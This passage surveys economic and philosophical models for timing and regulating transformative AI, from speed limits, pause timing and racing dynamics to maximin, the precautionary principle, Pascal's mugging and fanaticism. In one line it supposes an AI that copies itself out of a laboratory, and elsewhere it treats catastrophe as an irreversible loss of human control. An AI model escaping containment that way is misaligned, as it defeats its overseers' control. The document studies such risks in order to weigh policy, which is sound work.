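Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to technologies such as generative AI that spread through many industries. Society learns over time how harmful the technology is, but industries that have come to depend on it may be unable to switch back. They conclude that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time, because early caution leaves most of the economy able to avoid the technology if it turns out to be harmful.

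*Regulating Transformative Technologies* also finds that if the possible damage from a technology is large and proportional to its productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, since its failure would do more harm. Firms left to themselves adopt too quickly because part of the damage falls on other people. A single rule for all industries helps but generally cannot correct this fully.

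The economist Joshua Gans objects that time alone may reveal little. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, he argues that if regulators discover harms only by seeing AI in use, faster adoption is generally better because regulators can find problems and react to them sooner.

A version of the two-period example supports part of this argument. Suppose only use reveals the danger, and society tries the technology at 5% of full scale in the first period. If the trial also does only 5% of the damage, its expected value is

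0.9 × (0.5 + 10) − 0.1 × 0.05L = 9.45 − 0.005L

The trial is better than full adoption when L is above 90, and better than refusal when L is below 1,890. So learning by use is a good reason to start early, but it may still be best to start small.

A small trial of biased hiring software probably causes a small share of the damage that full adoption would, but a trial of an engineered virus, or of an AI that can copy itself out of the laboratory, might cause all of it. The trial would then be worth 9.45 − 0.1L, less than full adoption, because it carries the full risk and provides only a twentieth of the first period's benefit. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for harms that people can notice and reverse, and weakest for extinction.

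### Speed limits

A further problem is that the company building the technology usually knows more about it than the regulator does. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works well whatever the company knows. In their model, information arrives both as time passes and as the company scales the technology up, and scaling up is irreversible.

Their rule is a cap on the technology's scale at each date:

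1. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information.
2. That path becomes the limit. The company pays nothing below it and may not go above it.
3. The limit rises as planned, or more slowly or quickly if the regulator learns something new.

In the two-period example with L at 150, the limit would be zero in the first period and would disappear in the second if the test found no danger.

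Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, across every way the company might learn privately and a range of preferences it might have. The company may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan. The proof also assumes that the company is less cautious than society, because it ignores some of the harm or captures a large share of the gains. If such a company chooses to go slower than the limit, it must have found a reason that society would accept too, so its restraint does no harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

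Their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) instead proposed a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments. The newer rule needs no tax, so it is easier to explain and enforce.

The worst-case guarantee covers only what the regulator doesn't know about the company. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous and a value for the damage. If forecasters disagree about whether that probability is 0.1% or 30%, they will also disagree about the speed limit. The model has only one company, so it leaves out rivals in other countries who might ignore the limit.

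### The deaths that delay fails to prevent

About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might prevent many of those deaths. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. The analysis counts only the interests of people alive today.

In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises average life expectancy when

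(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Developing the technology raises average remaining life if the risk of immediate death is below 97%, or below 33% if success would add only 20 years. Both limits exceed Jones's 29% cutoff for rapid growth and halved mortality. The limits are based on averages. At a risk of 96%, average remaining life rises from 40 years to 56, although the median outcome is immediate death.

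Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's fall in the launch risk saves more expected life than that year's ordinary deaths cost. If m is the yearly death rate and k is the rate at which the launch risk falls, the best moment to launch comes when that risk has dropped to about

m / (k + m)

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years of life left on average, so he sets m at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column follows from the model.

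| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long wait makes the most sense when research progress is slow but useful. If research achieves almost nothing, waiting leads to more deaths for little benefit, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

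The death rate in Bostrom's model is too high for short delays. In reality, 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of the world's population and less than a third of the model's 2.5%. The model's rate is higher because it gives a child and a 90-year-old the same chance of dying this year, whereas most real deaths come late in life. With the real rate and a 10% yearly fall in risk, the level of risk at which it is best to launch drops from 19% to between 6% and 7%. Someone who starts from a risk of 20% should then wait roughly ten years instead of eight months.

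Discounting the future also lengthens the wait, since it reduces the value of living for centuries. If the risk stays at 50%, it is best to launch immediately without discounting, but never to launch at a discount rate of 3% a year. A better quality of life after launch shortens the wait, as does giving extra weight to people who are old, ill or poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait.

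In Bostrom's more detailed scenarios, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, at 25% for the next year and at 5% for the five years after that. The best pause between completing the system and releasing it is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom's slogan for this policy is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But these pauses end exactly when Bostrom assumes research slows down, so their length depends mostly on when he assumes the slowdowns happen.

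The scenarios with safety tests are more informative because they let the launch date depend on the results. Testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 in one scenario and shortens it from 6.3 years to 4.2 in another. People are better off in both than they would be with a fixed date, as the option-value argument implies.

### Replies to Bostrom

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his views of AI, was appalled. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a risk.

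The surgery analogy strengthens the point about consent, because a surgeon needs the patient's agreement even when an operation would clearly lengthen the patient's life. Bostrom's model can show that a gamble is good for people on average, but that does not give anyone the right to take it for them.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised similar objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Jan Kulveit objected that existing people want their children to survive and the world not to end, and that counting years of healthy life misses this. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse the narrow view as a complete ethics, but wanted to see what it implies because it may be part of a better view. He added that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. That is true, but people can care less about future generations without being indifferent to whether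 there are any.

Other readers thought Bostrom had neglected ordinary medicine. He agrees that treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait. In the scenario with three rates of progress and a starting risk of 50%, the best pause would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years if mortality before launch fell to the level he expects from superintelligence. He doesn't estimate how likely such treatments are, although they could change the answer more than many of the inputs he varies. Several readers also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent subjugation by whoever controls the AI, and including these outcomes would lower the acceptable risk.

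Bostrom says the analysis implies no particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones, or push development into military programmes. It might also leave developers with a stock of unused computing power that makes progress dangerously fast when the pause ends.

### Danger per month and danger per advance

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Whether a long delay reduces the danger depends partly on how the danger builds up.

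Gan distinguishes danger that accumulates with time from danger that comes with each advance. The distinction goes back to an earlier book by Bostrom, who called the first kind "state risk" and the second "step risk". Accidental nuclear war is a state risk, because the danger grows with every year that warheads exist, while the feared ignition of the atmosphere was a step risk.

An AI developer faces hazards from both making new advances and keeping its systems in use. Suppose it makes ten advances, each with a hazard of 2%, and its systems add a hazard of 0.5% for every month they are in use. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard.

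| Pace | Hazard from advances | Hazard from time | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 20% | 10% | 26% |
| 40 months, nothing learned | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 40 months, research halves both hazards | 10% | 10% | 18% |

Slowing down makes the developer less safe unless someone uses the extra time to learn. As in the two-period example, a delay without learning postpones the benefits, but here it also adds danger.

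When the delay happens matters too. Gan measures the value of a one-month pause as

mA − w

where m is the share of later danger that a month of safety research removes, A is the total hazard still ahead, and w is the monthly hazard of the systems that already exist. Early in development A is large and w is small. Near the end, most of the danger from further advances has passed and the existing systems are themselves very dangerous.

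In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed. A month's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 72%, but a pause after month 15.9 with the usual amount of safety research raises it. Gan finds that if stronger models make safety research more productive and early findings go out of date, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from month 0 to month 9.2.

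Growing computing power complicates this. If a developer stops for the first 12 months and learns nothing, its stock of chips still quadruples in the scenario. The developer then passes through the most dangerous levels more quickly, which lowers the risk by 4.7 percentage points. Gan assumes here that an advance is equally dangerous at any speed. If rushing makes mistakes more likely, the same pause could do harm, which is the danger Bostrom and the AI Futures Project see in unused computing power.

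### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* asks whether a regulator can promise both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control, to 4.9% a month for three companies combined. The deadline requires that no stage of AI development arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival cannot take the lead.

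The scenario begins when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and the monthly hazard passes the ceiling after 13 months. Gan's alternative is to learn first and then develop:

1. For 12 months, the laboratory puts all its computing power into safety research and builds no stronger models.
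2. It then follows its original 18-month path. Because its computing power has quadrupled, this takes an eighth of the total at the start of the second stage instead of half.
3. The rest of its computing power continues to go to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30.

Under this policy, the laboratory keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan's main estimate. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything in the first two years. If research is as productive as the main estimate, the risk under this policy is 2%. The laboratory could then choose a version with 7.5 months of initial research, which would reduce customers' loss to 4.1% of the five-year value and leave a risk of 8%.

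These inputs are subjective judgments. Both the 75% risk and the belief that outside safety assessors could reduce it to 40% come from the AI Futures Project. Gan derives the productivity of safety research from that second estimate. Gan also mentions much lower risk estimates from other forecasters, including 25% from the forecasting group Samotsvety and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. The scenario works out what follows from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so it cannot be evidence for them.

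The policy also depends on early research remaining useful. If half of what researchers learn about today's models fails to carry over to the final ones, the policy requires safety research to be more productive than Gan's main estimate. This is a serious weakness, because the laboratory would do a year of research before the most dangerous systems existed. Bostrom assumes nearly the opposite in his scenarios, that the best research becomes possible only once researchers have the finished system. The choice between an early pause and a late one depends largely on this disagreement, which experiments on successive generations of models could help resolve.

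A monthly ceiling on the hazard also allows a high cumulative risk. A hazard of 4.9% a month for 30 months gives a 77% probability of catastrophe. The learn-first policy is much safer than that only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period.

Some of the gain is available without any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which development continues at full speed and the computing power for safety research is taken from customers. If customers give up 11.5% of their services during the 18 months, an initial risk of 75% falls to 51%, and an initial risk of 25% falls to 14%.

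### Why rivals may run a risk that each would refuse

A developer with no competitors would have good reason to wait when facing these numbers, but in a race, waiting may only let someone else take the same risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even an enormous danger deters no one in this situation.

Suppose two countries can each deploy a powerful AI. If the AI works, the first country to deploy it gains 100 and the other gains nothing. The AI has a 10% chance of failing, in which case each country loses D, regardless of which one deployed it.

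| Choice | If D is 2,000 | If D is 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy first | −110 | −1,910 |
| Wait while the rival deploys | −200 | −2,000 |
| Wait while the rival also waits | 0 | 0 |

A country without rivals would refuse to deploy in both columns. A country that is sure its rival will deploy does better by 90 in either column if it goes first. The expected damage from the catastrophe is the same whether it deploys or waits, so D cancels out. Tan calls the conditions in which countries deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". The region grows as D rises, because a worse catastrophe makes deployment more harmful without changing what the racing countries do.

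The cancellation is exact only if the rival is certain to deploy. If D is 2,000, waiting is better when the chance that the rival deploys is below 55%, and if D is 20,000, that threshold rises to 95.5%. A larger catastrophe therefore favours restraint when each side thinks the other might hold back. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint is stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that the model describes the period before a race starts. That may be true, but a rival's next decision can still be uncertain once a race is under way. Tan also predicts that smaller AI disasters would not slow the race, but they might if they convinced each country that the other had become more cautious.

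Tan proposes either requiring the winner to share the prize equally, so that neither country in the example would gain by deploying first, or making whoever deploys liable for the harm to both sides. Gans also finds that liability after the event often works better than restrictions in advance, but nobody could collect damages after an extinction. Tan answers that liability would still deter careless deployment, since the same faults could cause smaller disasters after which courts still function. But it would deter developers only to the extent that they expect such disasters and could afford to pay the damages.

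Companies face a similar problem. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning, but it counts only its own part of the loss it might cause. In the model, racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common limit on research, set to maximise their joint payoff, would extend development to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%.

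Gan attributes most of the difference to the prize. Removing the contest for it, while each laboratory still ignores the harm to the others, closes more than 90% of the gap in risk, or 69% if the full-speed risk is 25%. Gan sets the strength of competition so that the model reproduces an 18-month race, so the model estimates how much difference a common rule would make if laboratories race this hard, but does not test whether they do.

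One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match it. Rules that don't restrict speed also have a limited effect. If every laboratory had to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. Gan's model implies that the accord will not slow them down.

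When the race is between countries, a leader may be able to do more alone. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) puts the risk of global catastrophe at 80% if two countries race, 29% if only the leader pauses for safety research, and 6.7% if both pause for two years. The leader can pause for only about 12 months before the other country overtakes it. These figures also come from a scenario, and they rise to 87%, 49% and 26% if development is half as fast.

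*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to agree on a moratorium. It also quotes the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a unilateral one would "hand an enormous advantage to China". An agreement between the United States and China would meet that objection only while each could trust the other to comply, which becomes harder as computing power grows. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start of a joint pause, but fewer than six after both have complied for two years.

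## Rules for choosing that do not rest on expected value

A regulator who uses expected value to set a speed limit on AI development needs a probability of disaster, and estimates range from a fraction of 1% to near certainty. Some other decision rules do not use probabilities. Others use them but give extra weight to the worst outcomes or ignore the least likely ones.

### Maximin, minimax regret and risk-weighted utility

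Under maximin, people choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Adopting the hypothetical technology could lead to a loss of 2,000 units and refusing it leads to no loss, so under this rule society should refuse. The answer would be the same if the possible loss were 1 unit or its probability were one in a million.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, also counts missed gains. The regret of an option is the gap between its result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the technology is safe, a society that refuses it misses a gain of 10. If it is dangerous, a society that adopts it loses 2,000 units it could have kept. Under minimax regret, society should choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again to refuse. If the possible gain were 3,000, society should adopt the technology under minimax regret but still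 refuse it under maximin. Neither rule uses probabilities, so under minimax regret society should adopt even if disaster were 99% likely.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody chooses can also change which of the other options is best. Suppose society could launch a crash programme that gains 3,000 if the technology is safe and loses 4,000 if it is not. The maximum regret is now 3,000 for refusing, 2,990 for ordinary adoption and 4,000 for the crash programme. Ordinary adoption has the smallest maximum regret, so society should adopt a technology that it would have refused if the crash programme had not been an option.

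The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, set out in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), keeps the probabilities. For a gamble with one bad and one good outcome, its value is

REU = u(bad) + r(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

where p is the probability of the good outcome. The chooser starts from the bad outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). If r(p) equals p, this is ordinary expected utility. For a cautious person r(p) is smaller than p, and a common example is p². If each unit of wealth is worth one unit of utility, the technology's value is then

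−2,000 + 0.99² × 2,010 ≈ −30

compared with an expected value of −10.1. The milder version, which risks 500 units, has an expected value of +4.9 but a risk-weighted value of −0.15, so a cautious society would narrowly refuse it.

| Rule | 1% chance of losing 500 | 1% chance of losing 2,000 | One-in-a-million chance of losing 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median outcome | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |
| Expected value | Adopt | Refuse | Adopt |
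| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | Refuse | Refuse | Adopt |
| Minimax regret | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Maximin | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Buchak's caution differs from the risk aversion that γ measures because it applies even when each extra unit of wealth is worth as much as the last. With r(p) = p², a small probability of the worst outcome counts about double. Jones's 4.9% cutoff for an AI that brings 10% growth would therefore fall to about 2.5%, a smaller change than moving γ from 2 to 3 would cause.

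Philosophers dispute whether this extra weight is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory and lists risk aversion as one of four major challenges to it. Under Buchak's rule, a society might, awkwardly, refuse the milder technology each time someone offers it but accept a thousand uses as a package, which has a risk-weighted value of about +4,000. A society that expects many such choices would do better to set one policy for all of them, at least if it can survive the losses.

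### When maximin makes sense

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but the Harvard law professor makes exceptions. One is Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, starts from three conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set for using maximin:

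1. People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
2. They care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threat must be realistic. In his example, option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds should choose B, because an extra $50 is not worth the chance of being shot.

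Few real precautions require giving up so little. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst cases for AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. He also imagines a society that faces some possible catastrophes of unknown probability and many lesser hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever is necessary to eliminate even one of the catastrophes, it may have nothing left to deal with those likely hazards.

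Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and what people lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly even when they have no probabilities. Refusing the hypothetical technology avoids a possible loss of 2,000 units but gives up a possible gain of 10. That looks worthwhile if the 10 units are a minor convenience, but much less so if they are a cure for a common cancer.

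Economists have long objected that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Sunstein replies that this objection depends on known probabilities, which are missing under Knightian uncertainty. His reply is sound but covers few cases because, as he concedes, regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities. If they put the risk of losing 2,000 units between 1% and 5%, the technology has a negative expected value throughout the range, so they can refuse it without using maximin. If the possible loss is only 100 units, the same range falls below the break-even probability of about 9%, so they can approve it. A range of 0.3% to 3% for the 2,000-unit loss is harder to judge because it includes the break-even probability of 0.5%.

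Published estimates for AI are mostly of this harder kind. Rawls's second condition also fails for a choice between advanced AI and none, because people might gain so much from longer lives. It fits better when developers can choose between two ways of building AI with similar benefits, one of which removes a possible catastrophe and has only modest drawbacks. Sunstein goes somewhat further and thinks strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability are reasonable if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. In his view, decision theory cannot settle how strong those measures should be, which is a matter of judgement.

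### The precautionary principle and the risk of ruin

The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) hold in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that nobody should take an action suspected of causing severe public harm unless it is nearly certain that the action is safe.

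The weak form lets a government refuse the invented technology before anyone has proved the danger, provided refusal is cost-effective. Refusal gives up 9.9 units on average and avoids an average loss of 20, so it is cost-effective. Refusing the milder version gives up the same amount but avoids an average loss of only 5, so it is not. Applied this way, the weak form gives the same answers as expected value. The strong form would rule out both versions because it requires near-certainty of safety, and a 1% risk is far too high for that.

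Taleb and colleagues limit the strong form of their precautionary principle to ruin, meaning irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system. They would leave a loss of 2,000 units to ordinary risk management if 200 later successes would make up for it. They would also leave small-scale nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, because they consider its damage local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which could spread everywhere. If the 1% outcome of the invented technology were extinction, they would refuse the technology whatever its benefit.

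Taleb and colleagues argue mainly from repetition. Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has a 37% chance of surviving, and someone who takes it 500 times has less than a 1% chance. Each gamble may look reasonable alone, but the same reasoning would justify the next one. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion follows only if the risk keeps coming back and does not shrink fast enough.

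| Risk of ruin | Chance of surviving 100 uses | Chance of surviving a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% on every use | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1% on the first use only | 99% | 99% |
| 1% at first, halving with each use | 98% | 98% |
| 1% divided by the number of the use (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, ...) | 95% | 87% |
| 1% chance that the technology is always fatal, otherwise none | 99% | 99% |

The last row resembles the fear that a nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere, because later tests added hardly any danger once the early ones had gone safely. In the fourth row, ruin is certain eventually, but it takes so long that the theorem matters little in practice.

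AI probably belongs between the first row and the third. Each more capable generation of models brings a new exposure to the risk, so developers cannot defend the next release by calling it a one-off. But the risk could fall if safety research advances faster than the models become more dangerous. A stable, well-tested system that nobody needs to replace would come closer to a one-off risk.

Ruin can also come from sources other than a new technology. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from all other causes, and a new technology would halve that risk but carries a one-off 1% risk of extinction. Humanity's chance of surviving the next century is 90% without the technology and 94% with it, so someone who cares only about avoiding ruin should adopt it. The ruin argument supports counting total risk over time, but it does not justify refusing every technology that adds to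 the risk at first.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is permanent, so the loss is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh it. As with any infinite loss, there is then no way to compare adopting a technology with refusing it if both carry some chance of extinction.

Critics of the strong form often object that it would stop people from crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that a pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. They answer the worry that scratching one's nose might end the world by pointing out that the Earth has survived trillions of small disturbances. Both replies are reasonable, but the second is a judgement about probability, so people applying the principle must still decide which suspected risks are large enough to take seriously.

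### Rare disasters caused by restriction

Restricting a technology also has a bad tail. Without advanced AI, a pandemic might arrive before anyone can design a vaccine, or an economy might stagnate until its politics turn violent. A government with the power to inspect every data centre might use that power against its opponents. *The End of Doom and Cost-Benefit Methodology* quotes the journalist Ron Bailey, who asks why nobody has applied the dismal theorem to the chance that bad government policy wrecks civilisation.

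The objection is very damaging to maximin. Suppose refusing the hypothetical technology carries a 0.5% chance of losing 2,000 units through one of these routes. Refusal and adoption then have the same worst case, so basic maximin gives no reason to prefer either. Strong precaution has a similar problem, since nobody can show with near-certainty that refusal is safe. The expected losses are also almost equal, at 10 units for refusal and 10.1 for adoption.

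But one tail may be more likely or more permanent than the other. If a government can repeal the restriction and recover half of the loss, the average loss from refusal is only 5 units, and refusal is clearly better. If the 1% outcome of adoption is extinction, no later government can reverse it, whereas societies have often recovered from bad laws and stagnant economies.

Concern about permanent harm can also count against restricting a technology. A dictatorship with advanced surveillance might last for centuries, and a society that stops developing technology might never acquire the means to deflect a large asteroid. The calculation should include these outcomes and their probabilities, which depend on the type of restriction. For example, a requirement to test models before release gives officials far less power than a worldwide system for monitoring computer chips.

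Taleb and colleagues give partial support to both sides. They warn that interventions meant to prevent harm can create new systemic risks, and they prefer removing a dangerous activity to adding a new structure to control it. But they are impatient with arguments about lost benefits. They compare growing modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and note that vitamin fortification is an alternative to golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A. That reply works when a safer substitute exists, but it does not help patients whose disease has no other treatment and no prospect of one.

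Missed gains can be as extreme as losses. Sunstein calls very unlikely but extraordinarily good results "miracles" and suggests that they may mirror worst cases. An analyst who includes a 0.1% chance of extinction should therefore include a 0.1% chance of an equally large benefit. The two cancel only if they are similar in size. Even then, someone who gives worst cases extra weight, as Buchak allows, would lean towards caution.

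### Pascal's mugging

When analysts count every imaginable disaster and miracle, the least likely ones can determine the result of the calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging, and Bostrom turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return double the money tomorrow. Pascal refuses because the mugger will probably not come back. The mugger replies that a 2,000-fold return would make the deal worthwhile even if the chance of getting it were one in 1,000. Whenever Pascal lowers the probability, the mugger raises the offer, until Pascal hands over the wallet for a promise of 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

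The same trick works with threats. Someone could announce that a new microchip has a one-in-10²⁰ chance of destroying 10³⁰ future lives. The expected loss is ten billion lives, so a government that maximises expected value should ban the chip, even though nobody has offered any evidence that it is dangerous.

One answer is that the probability should fall as the claim grows. If a promise ten times larger is at least ten times less credible, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Another answer is that baseless claims tend to cancel out. If nothing supports the threat about the chip, it is about equally conceivable that banning the chip would destroy those lives. Both answers work well against claims a stranger has made up, but they don't help when a respectable theory implies a tiny probability of an enormous result.

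### The debate over fanaticism

In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that any probability of a good enough outcome, however tiny, is better than a guaranteed modest benefit. Kosonen illustrates this with charities in *Expected Value Fanaticism*. One charity saves a life for certain. Another has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, which is ten lives on average, and many donors would accept that gamble. A third has a one-in-10²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives. That is also ten lives on average, but a donor who chooses it over the first charity lets someone die for almost no chance of helping anybody. The corresponding view about losses is that a tiny probability of a bad enough disaster outweighs any ordinary benefit.

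Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive but argues that rejecting it is worse. The simplest argument uses a series of small trades. In Kosonen's version, a devil offers a dying person ten happy years in place of one, with a 99.9% chance of success and immediate death otherwise. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the chance of success by 0.999. Every trade looks attractive, but after 50,000 of them the chance of success is below one in 10²¹. To avoid that result, the person must at some point refuse to give up 0.1% of the remaining chance of success, no matter how many extra years are offered.

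That implication seems tolerable, and Wilkinson admits that some people will accept it. The other arguments are harder to answer. People who reject fanaticism must either change how they rank two gambles when every payoff is multiplied by the same amount, or let an arbitrarily small change in probability outweigh an astronomical change in value. Their choices can also depend on events they cannot affect. For example, if each extra good life counts for less as the total grows, the value of a risky rescue or a government's AI policy today depends on how many good lives people led in ancient Egypt.

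In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 for what became the St. Petersburg game. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. Yet someone who pays $1 million to play has about a one-in-500,000 chance of getting the money back. Monton argues that people who maximise expected utility in such cases will very probably end up poor for no good reason.

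Monton adds that people live only once, so they cannot rely on a long run of gambles to average out. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, and that with enough of them, even very unlikely bets eventually succeed. This answer is reasonable for charities that fund thousands of independent projects, but weaker for extinction, because everyone shares a single outcome and no further bets can follow a loss.

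Both views have strange consequences. Someone who maximises expected value would pay to exchange any winnings from the St. Petersburg game for another play, because the winnings are finite and another play has infinite expected value. Kosonen also shows that some principles used to support fanaticism conflict once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes. Tarsney (2026) defends a middle position, on which rational people may differ in how much weight they give to extreme risks but may not adopt the most sweeping form of either view. That is probably the most defensible conclusion for now, although it gives a regulator little guidance about any particular tiny risk.

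### Where a threshold would lie

Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a cut-off. Risk managers call risks below it *de minimis*, and Martin Smith, a philosopher at Edinburgh, notes that ignoring them is controversial. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a cut-off of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, has "no doubt" that the cut-off is below one in 100 but does not pick a number.

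Any fixed probability threshold can exclude outcomes that matter if people apply it to one outcome at a time. In Pruss's example, a player receives a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. With 10,000 possible results and a threshold of one in 1,000, every result is too unlikely to count, although the average prize is about $5,000 and the worst loss is $1. An analyst could likewise exclude a 1% chance of extinction from AI by dividing it into 20 scenarios of 0.05% each. The threshold should therefore apply to the total probability of all outcomes at least as bad as the one being considered.

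The threshold should also apply to the total risk over time, which is the useful part of the ruin argument. A yearly risk of 0.05% looks negligible against a 0.1% threshold, but over 1,000 years it adds up to a 39% chance of disaster.

Probabilities of a few percent are well above any threshold these philosophers propose. Wilkinson says 1% "is not so low" and cites experiments in which people foolishly ignored risks of that size. In one, some participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

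A probability of a few per thousand is also too large to dismiss as a Pascal's mugging. The tournament superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's threshold, and the AI experts' 3% is 300 times. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* criticises the current use of "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with a low probability and huge stakes. That misuse is common in disputes about AI. A sceptic can reasonably object that 3% is badly estimated, but that objection has to rest on the evidence, because the size of the number does not support it.

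The label fits some other figures better. Before the collider experiments, physicists calculated risks of about one in a billion or less, and the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2030 was one in a million. People disagree about whether probabilities this small should affect a decision, even with the whole world at stake. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt against a very small risk is not fanatical, but denies that this justifies unlimited sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous benefit. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence about more burdensome precautions.

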